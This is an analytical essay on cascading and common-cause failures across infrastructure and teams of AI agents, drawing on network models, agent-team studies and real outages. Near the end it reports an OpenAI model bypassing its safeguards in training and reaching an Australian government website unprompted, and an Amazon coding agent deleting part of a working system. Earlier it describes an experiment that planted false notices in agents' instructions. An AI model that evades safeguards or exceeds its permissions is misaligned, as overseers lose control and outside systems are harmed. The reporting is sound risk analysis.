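The first is *interactive complexity*. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, a system is complex when no single operator can immediately tell what an action will lead to. The second is *tight coupling*. A coupling is a link through which one system's state changes another's, and it is tight when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision. A nuclear plant is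 both complex and tightly coupled.

In the branching model, complexity makes *R* hard to estimate, because assessors don't know all the routes a failure could take. Tight coupling keeps *R* high, because nobody has time to stop one failure from causing the next. The town could loosen its coupling by adding tanks that hold six hours of water. If four fifths of the blackouts that now stop the water supply are shorter than that, the chance that a blackout cuts off the water falls from 50% to 10%.

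AI can tighten or loosen the coupling between systems. A grid controller that sheds load within a second leaves the water company no time to object, but a pumping controller that reacts just as fast could conserve water before the tanks run low.

Perrow's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because any accident with a constant yearly probability above zero will happen eventually, whether that means once in ten years or once in a million. His two properties have no units and don't give an accident rate, so a plant with a clean record might be a counterexample or might have been lucky. The theory helps engineers decide where to add slack, but it can't be used to show that one AI system belongs in a higher tier than another.

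### Networks that collapse suddenly

Physicists have studied a harsher possibility, in which two networks keep each other running. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled a power network and the network of computers that controls it. Each power station depends on one computer for control, and each computer depends on one station for electricity. Both also need a connection to the largest surviving cluster in their own network. A cascade then runs as follows:

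1. Some power stations fail, and so do the computers that depend on them.
2. The remaining stations split into clusters. Those outside the largest cluster stop working, and their computers stop too.
3. The loss of those computers splits the computer network, which disables more stations.
4. The damage passes back and forth until nothing more breaks away.

Suppose each node has an average of four randomly placed links within its own network. A single such network keeps a large working cluster until three quarters of its nodes have failed, and the cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as the losses approach that limit. The interdependent pair collapses when only about 39% of the stations fail at the start, according to Buldyrev and colleagues' formulas. Just short of that point, about 31% of each network still works, but a slightly larger initial failure leaves almost none of it working.

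The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) draws the same contrast between a continuous decline in isolated networks and an abrupt collapse in interdependent ones. An operator who expects service to decline gradually before it fails could therefore get much less warning than usual.

Buldyrev and colleagues found that a pair of interdependent networks is more vulnerable to random failures when the number of links varies more from node to node. The opposite is true of a single network, where having a few heavily connected hubs helps because most random failures miss them. In a pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, which is easily cut off and causes the hub to fail.

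These results depend on strong assumptions. Everything outside the largest cluster fails, although a real town cut off from the national grid might run on a local generator. Every node depends completely on its partner, with no battery as backup. Most importantly, the model leaves out the benefits of connecting the networks. Real control computers can stop a blackout from spreading, but the computers in the model can only fail and shut down a power station. The results therefore could not have shown that connecting the networks helps.

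### Connections that make networks safer

In other models, connections can help. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, used a "sandpile" model, in which grains of sand, representing load on a power grid, fall on random nodes. A node that holds more than its capacity topples and sheds its sand onto its neighbours, which may topple in turn.

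Brummitt and colleagues connected two such networks and varied the share of nodes with a link to the other network. Raising that share from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a large cascade in one of the networks by 70%, because the other network could absorb the extra load. Above an intermediate share, the chance rose again because more links let load from the other network spread across. The added links also raised the total load the two networks could hold, which contributed to larger cascades.

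The level of connection that is best for one network is not necessarily best for the other, or for the two combined. As the number of links grew, the largest cascades across both networks became larger, even while each network was protecting itself. When the networks differed, for example in capacity, no single level of connection suited both. A utility could correctly report that a new link had made its own grid safer, even though a larger regional blackout had become possible.

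The sandpile model has its own weakness. It passes load only to neighbouring substations, but when a power line fails, the current reroutes along every parallel path and may overload equipment hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, simulated this rerouting on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They added a communication network through which a control centre could read measurements and order cuts in supply or demand to relieve overloaded lines. Then they disabled nodes at random and measured how often the grid still served at least half of its original demand.

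They tried three versions of the connection:

| What happens when something fails | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|
| A communication failure immediately trips the power equipment at that location | Grid becomes more fragile |
| Communication nodes always keep running on batteries | Grid becomes more robust |
| The more power a location loses, the likelier its communication node is to fail | Grid becomes more robust |

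The first version departs from normal practice, because engineers try to keep a power failure from causing a communication failure and vice versa. In the third version, a location that lost half its power had a 50% chance of also losing communication, and connection still helped. But in a simple model like Buldyrev and colleagues', more connection made things worse.

A link raises *R* by giving failures another route, and lowers it by adding spare capacity or a controller that can interrupt the cascade. The net effect depends on the link's design, so premise 3 of the combination claim, that connections increase danger, is false as a general rule.

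Korkali and colleagues' result may still be too favourable to an AI-controlled grid. In their simulation, the control centre can lose contact with part of the grid, but it chooses the best action for the information it has. They don't model a controller that misreads the situation and sends a harmful order through a working network.

### How a false claim spreads among agents

AI agents can pass on mistakes as well as breakdowns. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In the town, the grid and pumping controllers would miscoordinate if both shifted work to the same hour to avoid a peak. They would conflict if they competed for scarce electricity. Two suppliers' pricing agents would collude if they kept prices high together.

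Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely. Two of them are close to cascades. In *network effects*, a small change spreads through the connections between agents. In *destabilising dynamics*, agents' reactions to one another feed back and grow. Collusion need not involve a cascade, since every colluding agent may be doing exactly what its owner wants. *R* therefore measures only part of the danger from groups of agents.

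Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a spreading model to teams of language-model agents. In each round, an agent adopts a false claim with probability *β* from each agent it reads that already holds the claim. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability *δ*. While few agents hold it, the claim spreads if

*β* × *ρ* > *δ*,

where *ρ* (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording who reads whom) measures how strongly the team's messages feed back into it. If every agent reads exactly three others, *ρ* is 3. The ratio *βρ*/*δ* plays the part of *R*: it is roughly the number of agents that one holder persuades before giving up the claim.

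| Shape of the team | *β* | *δ* | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports to a central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Agents work in sequence | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Sequence with sideways messages | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Everyone shares with everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Agents in the last kind of team were less likely to adopt a claim from any one colleague, but they heard it from many. If each agent read three others, *βρ* would be 1.11, about 44 times *δ*. The claim would spread at first even if every agent dropped it after one round.

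The threshold can miss a cascade. If messages only travel forward along a chain, *ρ* is zero and the formula predicts no growth, but a falsehood can still pass from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio as a heuristic, not a calibrated measure of risk.

To see how a claim spreads, researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions in six widely used software frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in some teams with a reviewer. In one framework, the claim reached the whole team when it started with the supervisor, but only 9.7% of the team when it started with an ordinary worker.

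The experiment measures how far a trusted falsehood spreads, not how often one arises. Agents tend to trust their own instructions, so planting the falsehood there made it more likely to spread. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the finished work in most of the settings they tried.

A filter was added that compares each new claim with a record of confirmed ones and sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them. Across tests that included deliberately deceptive messages, it kept the falsehood out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs, against 32% when agents only reviewed their own work. Its role in the team is roughly that of the control centre in the Polish grid. With the filter, each usable result took 1.7 to 4.5 times as much text processing.

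### When teams do better than one agent

A team that spreads errors may still outperform a single agent, so studies need to compare the two. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 260 configurations of models, tasks and team structures. It gave teams and single agents the same tools and total computing budget.

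The largest improvement was 80.8%, on financial analysis, where success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with a coordinator in charge. That work divides naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. The largest decline was 70.0%, on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where success fell from 56.8% to 17.0% when agents worked separately. Each step in that task depends on the one before, so dividing it took effort without saving any. Across all the tasks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%.

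In the study, agents that worked without checking one another had an "error amplification" of 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated this *trace-level* measure from the text that agents produce while working, to gauge the extra work that coordination failures create. It does not mean that unchecked teams fail 17 times as often.

The ratio of failed tasks is far smaller. A single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and so failed on 53.4%. Unchecked teams succeeded on 37.0% and failed on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times as many failures. The same calculation for the other structures gives:

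| Structure | Trace-level amplification | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, no checking | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents debate as equals | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, a little above what these average success rates imply. By either calculation, teams failed far fewer than 17 times as many tasks as a single agent. Teams whose agents debated as equals failed slightly less often than a single agent.

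The 17.2 figure also doesn't measure one agent's failure causing another's, because the unchecked agents exchanged no messages. The software joined their answers together, and their mistakes reached the final answer because nobody checked for them. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, trace-level amplification by itself had no statistically significant effect on performance.

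The models date from 2025, and today's are much stronger. Teams of agents may therefore be less useful now, because the study found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task.

### An error in one agent or in all of them

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that tests six kinds of agent team on questions that require facts from several documents. It runs each question once normally and again with an error added, either to one agent's input or to the input that all the agents share.

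In tests of three models, all from the Qwen family, giving an error to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while giving the same error to every agent lowered it by 16 to 27 points. In one team where all the agents exchanged messages, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

The shared error enters at more points than a local one, which accounts for some of the difference. But the other agents contained most local errors, and they had much less chance of correcting an error they had all received. In these teams, a common cause did more damage than a cascade, which is a reason to look for shared inputs before counting the links between agents.

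The result does not necessarily contradict the near-total spread that Xie and colleagues observed, because the two experiments measured different things. Xie and colleagues put a falsehood in trusted instructions and counted the agents that relied on it. Yu and colleagues disturbed one agent's input and checked the team's final answer, which can be correct even when the team repeats a false statement.

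Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how strongly a whole team would react to an error. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined those measurements according to who sends messages to whom. The calculation adds up effects along paths of one step, two steps and so on, much like 1 + *R* + *R*² + …. Because each job ends, the sum stops at the longest path, so there is no runaway threshold.

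The predictions put the setups in nearly the right order, with an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the connections between agents. Predicting the size of the reaction was harder, and in a wider test on ten subjects the typical error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49 on the study's scale. An assessor might therefore learn something about a combined system by testing its members separately, if the tests record how each one responds to bad input and the assessor knows how they are connected.

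### Gradual weakening before a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh extends the idea of a cascade to whole societies in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She describes a slow route to catastrophe, in which disruptions such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic damage accumulate and weaken institutions until a shock that a healthy society would have survived sets off a collapse. Much of the debate about AI catastrophe concerns a single decisive event instead, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

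The branching model shows how this could work. Suppose that each disruption makes institutions slightly worse at containing the next problem, and *R* rises over the years from 0.5 to 0.95. A shock of the same size would then lead to 20 failures instead of two. An assessor who ranked the earlier disruptions one at a time might reasonably have put every one of them in a low tier.

However, the argument holds only if the damage lasts. Suppose *R* starts at 0.4 and each year new disruptions add 0.05, while repairs remove a tenth of the accumulated increase. *R* then levels off at 0.9, below the threshold of 1. If the disruptions stay the same but repairs remove only a twentieth, *R* crosses the threshold after about 18 years.

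Disruptions can also prompt repairs. A company that suffers a small cyberattack may fix a weakness that would have let in a larger one. Brummitt and colleagues found something similar in their sandpile model, where the arrangement that best suppressed small cascades made the largest ones worse. Putting out every small forest fire likewise leaves more fuel for a big one. A society with no minor AI failures might be less prepared for a major one.

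Kasirzadeh relies on philosophical argument and a constructed scenario, which show that the slow route is coherent but not how probable it is. She also assumes that very different harms weaken the same defences. Distrust of the news might slow the response to a blackout, for example, but nobody has measured by how much. The most useful evidence would be recovery times. If banks, utilities and public agencies took longer to recover from each successive, comparable AI failure, that would support her argument well before any collapse.

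## What failures in critical infrastructure show

Engineers were tracing failures from one public service to another long before any of those services used AI. In *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) sorted the links into four kinds. The imaginary town could have all of them:

- **Physical:** one service needs what another produces. The pumps need electricity.
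- **Cyber:** one service needs information from another. The pumping controller needs the grid's prices.
- **Geographic:** two services share a place. A flood could destroy a bridge that carries both a power cable and a water main.
- **Logical:** the link works in some other way, usually through people's decisions. If the bus company raised its fares, more people would take taxis.

Logical links are easy to overlook because they involve no wire or pipe. In 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and the company chose to shut the pipeline down. The Carnegie Endowment primer *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) uses the case to show how an attack on computers can disrupt road transport through a link that isn't digital.

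Besides cascades and common-cause failures, Rinaldi and colleagues described *escalating failures*, in which a problem in one service makes a separate problem in another worse or slower to repair. For example, a closed road might delay a crew going to repair a power line.

### Links through software

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO argue in *SoK* that AI adds links that the older scheme does not fully capture. For instance, someone could tamper with a demand forecast and cause a grid controller to schedule the wrong amount of power. Protective relays might then react to the imbalance and spread the outage. Physical failures often take hours to spread, but software can pass on an error before an operator has read the first alert. AI systems that protect neighbouring equipment could also react to one another and amplify a disturbance.

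Most of these are cyber links in Rinaldi and colleagues' sense, since information passes from one system to another. A shared model is harder to classify because two utilities can run copies of it without exchanging anything. It most resembles a geographic link, such as the one between two cables under the same bridge, which are exposed to the same flood. Copies of a model are likewise exposed to the same defect, even if they run a thousand miles apart.

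Evidence that AI has caused failures to spread this way is thin. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 dealt with new abilities for attackers and defenders, and only 23 with failures spreading between systems. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often these events occur. Thapa and colleagues say the evidence on spreading failures is sparse because such cascades are hard to observe. Power grids and cloud computing have much better records, although most concern ordinary software.

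### Two blackouts

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its final report on the event in 2004. It traced the start to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, and nothing tells the operators |
| 14:41 | The server running it fails, and a backup takes over |
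| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three major power lines sag into trees and switch off |
| 16:05 | A fourth major line switches off, and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | The cascade is largely over |

The backup server gave little protection because the alarm program was still stalled when it was transferred there. Technicians received an automatic message about the failed server and restarted it, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked. A regional coordinator might have noticed the trouble, but its monitoring software was not working for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to turn them back on.

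Each time a line failed, more current moved to the others. The fourth line had no short circuit, but its relay disconnected it because the heavy current and low voltage resembled one. The cascade eventually weakened with distance. Strong networks to the south and west absorbed the power swings, and some areas cut off from the grid kept running because they had enough generation of their own.

The task force concluded that operators could have prevented the blackout by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout interrupted. Nobody ordered the cut because the operators did not know they had an emergency.

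The failures did much more harm together than they would have done separately. Grids are supposed to survive the loss of any single line, and a broken alarm harms nobody when nothing else goes wrong. The task force cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that it led to about 90 extra deaths in New York City. The blackout also stopped Cleveland's water pumps, through the same physical link as in the imaginary town.

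The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 unfolded in seconds. In the half hour before it, power and voltage on the grid had swung back and forth twice, according to a factual report published that October by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, but these steps also raised the voltage.

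High voltage can damage equipment, so power plants disconnect when it passes a limit. A transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Around 20 seconds later, plants near Badajoz supplying another 727 megawatts disconnected, and more followed. Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Within 27 seconds of the first loss, the Spanish and Portuguese grids had collapsed.

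Little more than 2,000 megawatts of generation disconnected before the final collapse. Europe's grid keeps enough reserve power to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, so an assessor who added up the missing generation would have expected the grid to survive. That total would have been correct, but it would not have measured voltage, which was the actual danger.

Spain's power lines to France disconnected automatically, which kept the collapse from spreading across Europe. Spain then used power from France and Morocco to help restart its grid, and had restored its transmission network by early the next morning.

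Both blackouts were cascades. The Iberian one also involved a harmful interaction, because equipment that protected each plant made conditions worse for the others. Thapa and colleagues worry that AI protection systems will amplify disturbances, as ordinary protection equipment did in that blackout.

### Faults in shared software

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the update relied on 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing input, it read memory it should not have. Because the program ran at the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they used settings that ignored the 21st input.

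CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not installed it, but technicians had to repair many of the others by hand. About 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July. The company has since released such updates in stages.

This was a common-cause failure, meaning that the computers failed from a shared cause rather than by crashing one another. It affected less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, so the number of broken computers is a poor measure of how widely the failure disrupted services.

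Millions of computers crashing at once can do more harm than the same number crashing separately, because repairs form a queue. Suppose an office has 1,000 computers and five technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes. If the computers crash on different days, the office loses 1,000 × 0.25, or 250 computer-hours. If they all crash together, the last repair finishes after 50 hours and the average computer is out of use for about 25. The office then loses around 25,000 computer-hours, 100 times as many, from the same number of crashes.

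Other large outages have begun with automated systems interfering with one another. In October 2021 someone at Facebook entered a bad command during routine maintenance. An auditing tool should have blocked it, but according to Forscey and colleagues, a bug let it through, and it disconnected all of the company's data centres. Facebook's address servers reacted by withdrawing the public information that browsers needed to find the site. The network failure then kept engineers from reaching the affected systems, even in person, which made this an escalating failure as well. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours.

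Amazon's cloud outage of 20 October 2025 had a similar origin. According to the company's own account, the first service to fail was DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. Amazon keeps its internet addresses up to date with several copies of an automated program, which work independently so that one can carry on if another fails. The copies got in each other's way:

1. One copy ran unusually slowly while applying an old list of addresses.
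2. A second copy applied a newer list, then began deleting lists that were out of date.
3. The slow copy finished and replaced the newer list with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted the old list, which was now the one in use.

This left the database with no address in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, and the automation could not repair the record. Engineers restored it by hand in less than three hours. By then the failure had spread to the system that starts rented computers, which needed the database to track its physical servers. When the database came back, that system had so many servers to check that its work timed out and started again. Later, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service because newly started machines had not yet received their network settings.

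The outage continued for nearly 12 hours after the database recovered. Engineers ended it by slowing incoming requests, restarting parts of the system and turning off some automatic checks. Amazon also disabled the address program worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

The Amazon failure was a harmful interaction that became a cascade. Neither copy of the program would have deleted the live address working alone, so the backup copies, which Amazon had installed to reduce risk, helped make the outage possible. But the outage does not show that a single copy would have been safer, because nobody knows how many failures the extra copies had prevented.

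### Precautions that everyone takes at once

Data centres switch to backup power when the grid becomes unreliable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, reviewed a case in which many did so at once. On 10 July 2024, surge-protection equipment failed on a power line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds.

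Many data centres had backup systems that counted the dips. After three dips within a minute, these systems switched the data centres to their own power until someone reconnected them by hand. About 60 data centres disconnected, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. When demand falls suddenly, a grid has too much power, so its frequency and voltage rise. The grid kept running, and operators brought the voltage back down by disconnecting equipment that had been supporting it.

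The lost demand averaged 25 megawatts per data centre, which would barely affect a large grid. The rise in frequency is roughly proportional to the lost demand, so losing 60 data centres has about 60 times the effect of losing one. The harm does not grow in the same proportion, because equipment begins to disconnect only when the frequency or voltage crosses a limit. If a grid could absorb a sudden loss of 2,000 megawatts, 60 such data centres could disconnect at once without causing a blackout, but losing 90 would exceed the grid's limit. Testing one data centre's backup system would not reveal this risk.

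NERC's case was a common-cause failure that operators contained. The same voltage dips reached many sites with similar settings, and no data centre caused another to disconnect from the grid. NERC did not blame the software inside the data centres, so the event does not show how AI models fail. It matters for AI because AI needs data centres, and more of them will share the same grids.

A blackout in San Francisco did affect an AI system. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. In a blog post three days later, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee. The blackout caused a surge in these requests, and some cars added to the congestion by waiting in the road for a response.

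Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so most of the cars could evidently handle one. The checks created a queue when much of the fleet requested help at once, though they had looked cautious for a single car. Waymo suspended the service that evening, then changed its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

This was a cascade from the grid to the taxis, as in the imaginary town. The harm was probably more than additive, because the same cars would have caused little trouble if the power had stayed on, and the blackout would have caused less congestion without stationary taxis. But nobody has published figures for the extra delay to other drivers and emergency vehicles. If the cars had been less ready to stop, they might have caused collisions, which would have been worse than a traffic jam.

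### Where AI was involved

Few of the failures documented in 2026 involved several infrastructure systems. In February the *Financial Times* reported that an Amazon coding agent called Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 by deleting and rebuilding part of a working system. Amazon blamed an employee's excessive access permissions rather than the AI, and said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region. Both explanations of this small failure can be true, since a permission that is safe for a careful engineer may be unsafe for an agent.

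A case in Australia attracted more attention. Mills (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia*, reports that an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training in June and accessed an Australian government website unprompted. The authorities did not learn of it until September. The incident affected Services Australia, which handles welfare payments, and led to the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* by the prime minister's department (PM&C). PM&C calls the incident an early real-world example of the risks and governance challenges of advanced AI. It is good evidence that an AI system can get from its developer's computers into a public agency's, but neither Mills nor PM&C describes one service's failure bringing down another, so it is not evidence of a cascade.

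The table compares all these cases. Its last column is about the harm from each event, not the expected loss per year.

| Event | Kind of failure | Role of AI | More than additive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Cascade | None | Yes |
| Facebook, 2021 | Harmful interaction, then escalation | None reported | Yes |
| Virginia data centres, 2024 | Common cause, contained | None in the fault | No sign of it |
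| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Common cause | None in the fault | Yes, because of repair queues |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Harmful interaction and cascade | None reported | Yes |
| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | Harmful interaction, then cascade | None reported | Yes |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Single failure, contained | Agent made the change | No sign of it |
| San Francisco, 2025 | Cascade, contained | Driverless cars | Probably |
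| Services Australia, 2026 | Single system crossing a boundary | Model in training | No sign of it |

CrowdStrike advertises its security software as using AI and machine learning, but the part that failed was an ordinary configuration file, so citing the outage as an AI disaster is misleading. Only three of the nine cases involved AI in the failure itself, and only San Francisco combined an AI system with a failure in another essential service.

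The other cases are still relevant to AI because an AI model can reach its users through the same kind of update as CrowdStrike's and run in the same kind of data centre as Amazon's programs. Releasing updates in stages works just as well for AI models, since it keeps a supplier from sending a faulty one to every customer at once. The cases therefore support the premise that connections between automated systems can change the harm, and they show that the joint harm can exceed the sum of the harms each system would cause alone.

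We can't use these failures to estimate how often AI systems will fail. In the October outage, the two copies of Amazon's program followed fixed rules, so engineers could reconstruct the conflict step by step and prevent it from happening again. Two AI agents might resolve the same conflict sensibly, or they might create a new one that no engineer can reproduce. The outage doesn't show which is more likely.

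The cases also do not show how likely such failures are. To estimate that, we would need to know how often similar faults occur without causing one.

### The failures that come to nothing

Contained faults rarely make the news, so news coverage can make faults seem more likely to spread than they are. Suppose a country's infrastructure has 1,000 faults a year, of which ten spread and engineers contain the other 990. If newspapers covered all ten that spread and 1% of the rest, a reader would see about 20 stories. Half would be about faults that spread, although only 1% of all faults do.

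Forscey and colleagues give a larger example of containment from 2002, when attackers disabled nine of the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's address system but the internet kept working. They point out that the major digital failures up to 2022 were all contained, and that none did nearly as much harm as the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. But they think many could have done more damage if a safeguard had failed or an attacker had wanted it. A list of near misses can therefore be a reason to trust the safeguards or to worry about how often we need them.

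Most cyber incidents recorded in Australia in the 2025–26 financial year were small. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) reports that the national cybersecurity centre responded to 1,524 incidents that year. None denied anyone access to an essential system, and 40, or 2.6%, were classed as extensive. If the incidents were independent and the average chance of such a loss had been as high as 1 in 500 per incident, the chance of a year with none would have been about 5%. However, the incidents were probably not independent, because attackers can hit many targets through the same flaw. The figure also does not rule out a much rarer disaster.

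The count covers only incidents to which the centre responded. The authorities learned of the OpenAI incident in September, after the financial year had ended, so it presumably isn't among the 1,524. Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre's *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review* (2025) notes that service providers do not always tell their customers about technical outages. Such secrecy keeps some serious faults out of every count, while selective news coverage exaggerates the share of faults that spread.

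*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure across Critical Infrastructures* (Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) is a more systematic study that also relied on media reports of infrastructure incidents. It found that cascades were fairly common but started mostly in energy and telecommunications, and that few of the many possible links between sectors showed up in practice. Failures that passed back and forth between two sectors were rare. These findings are a reason not to treat every conceivable link between services as a serious danger. But the study predates the widespread use of cloud computing and AI, which may have made some of those links more important.

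Better records would help. Xinhua's *Australia lacks national measure of critical infrastructure resilience* (2026) describes a November report by the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering. The report calls for a national assessment of dependencies and for measuring the length of outages, recovery times and how often failures cascade. The academy prepared it with Fortinet, which sells cybersecurity, so the report's warnings about growing threats deserve some caution. The call for measurement is easier to accept because the results could show that cascades are rarer than the company fears.

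### Australia's "threat multiplier"

Australia's latest official assessments describe AI in terms close to the claim that risks multiply. According to Mills, the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre's 2026 review moved AI from an "emerging technology risk" to a "dominant threat multiplier" for energy, water, transport and other services. The stated reason is that AI lets less capable attackers use techniques that once required expertise and money. Mills adds that the review warns of AI producing malware variants faster than traditional defences can recognise them, but gives no figure for the rate.

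On this account, AI multiplies the ability of attackers. The centre likewise warned in its 2025 review that AI tools can "magnify the capabilities of threat actors". More capable attackers make each separate risk larger, even if the risks are unrelated, but that does not imply that two AI systems are more dangerous together than apart.

The 2025 edition also explains that the centre compares risks by plotting each one's plausibility against its worst-case damage. It does this using "structured qualitative analysis", which means expert judgment rather than measurement. Multiplying the two would not give an expected loss, because the plausibility of a hazard is usually not the probability of its worst outcome.

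AI implementation was one of five cyber risks in that edition, but it was not in the top five for plausibility or for damage. "Significant disruption from interdependent infrastructure", listed under natural hazards, ranked third for plausibility and fifth for damage. The only other risk in both top fives was a cyber incident with extreme impact. Australian officials were thus more worried in 2025 about connections between services than about the adoption of AI.

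If AI is multiplying the threat, the effect should eventually appear in counts of attacks. The figures that Xinhua reports give a mixed picture:

| Australian figures | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that drew a response | 1,253 | 1,524 | +22% |
| Against federal government or critical infrastructure | 461 | 576 | +25% |
| Against national security or systems of national significance | 50 | 23 | −54% |
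| Cybercrime reports from the public | About 82,000 | 82,000 | Little change |

Even if AI caused the whole rise in the first row, it would have multiplied incidents by 1.22. Its effect on attempted attacks could be larger, since better defences may have stopped many of them, and defenders use AI too. Attacks on the most important systems could have fallen because of better protection or a change in attackers' priorities. The numbers are small, so the fall could also be due to chance. None of these counts separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so we can't use them to tell how large the multiplier is, or whether it is above 1.

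### Dependence in both directions

AI systems also rely on the infrastructure they help to run. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky published on 3 December 2026, observes that AI is becoming essential to managing energy, transport and communications in the United States, while AI itself needs electricity, water, data centres and telecommunications. The paper compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. It calls for protective measures now, before AI becomes too expensive to remove or redesign.

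When two systems depend on each other, an ordinary outage can become hard to end. Suppose the town's grid controller runs in a data centre powered by the same grid. A blackout would shut down the software needed to restore power. Facebook's engineers faced a similar problem when the failure they had to repair also locked them out. In the network models where two systems keep each other running, this kind of loop can cause a sudden collapse, but those models leave out batteries and generators.

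Real data centres have backup power, as the Virginia event showed, so the loop closes only if a blackout outlasts it. If the town's data centre stored enough diesel for 48 hours, it would have lasted through the Iberian blackout. It would have needed a fuel delivery in the 2003 blackout, when some parts of the United States waited up to four days for power.

The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre notes that diesel provides backup electricity for Australian hospitals, water services, telecommunications and data centres, and that Australia refines only about 13% of its own diesel. A disruption to shipping could therefore interrupt fuel deliveries and weaken all these backups at the same time, a risk that testing each generator would not reveal.

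Pendleton and colleagues also worry that AI will gradually replace human workers, leaving fewer chances for anyone to step in. The outages partly support this concern. Technicians repaired the computers of CrowdStrike's customers by hand, Amazon's engineers restored an address that their automation could not, and people reconnected the data centres in Virginia. In San Francisco, a shortage of people able to respond to the cars was part of the problem. AI might speed up some of these repairs, but a utility that dismissed its engineers on that assumption would depend on the AI still working during the failure it was supposed to fix.

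## Assigning a tier to a combination

A town's grid controller may run in a data centre that depends on the same grid. Giving each a tier does not determine the tier for the two combined. To assign a combined tier, a regulator could use the highest tier of any part, add the parts' scores, raise the tier when parts are linked, or model the whole combination and rank the result.

### Four rules for one town

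Suppose the town sorts its systems by expected yearly loss:

| Tier | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under $50,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 to $5 million |
| 4 | $5 million or more |

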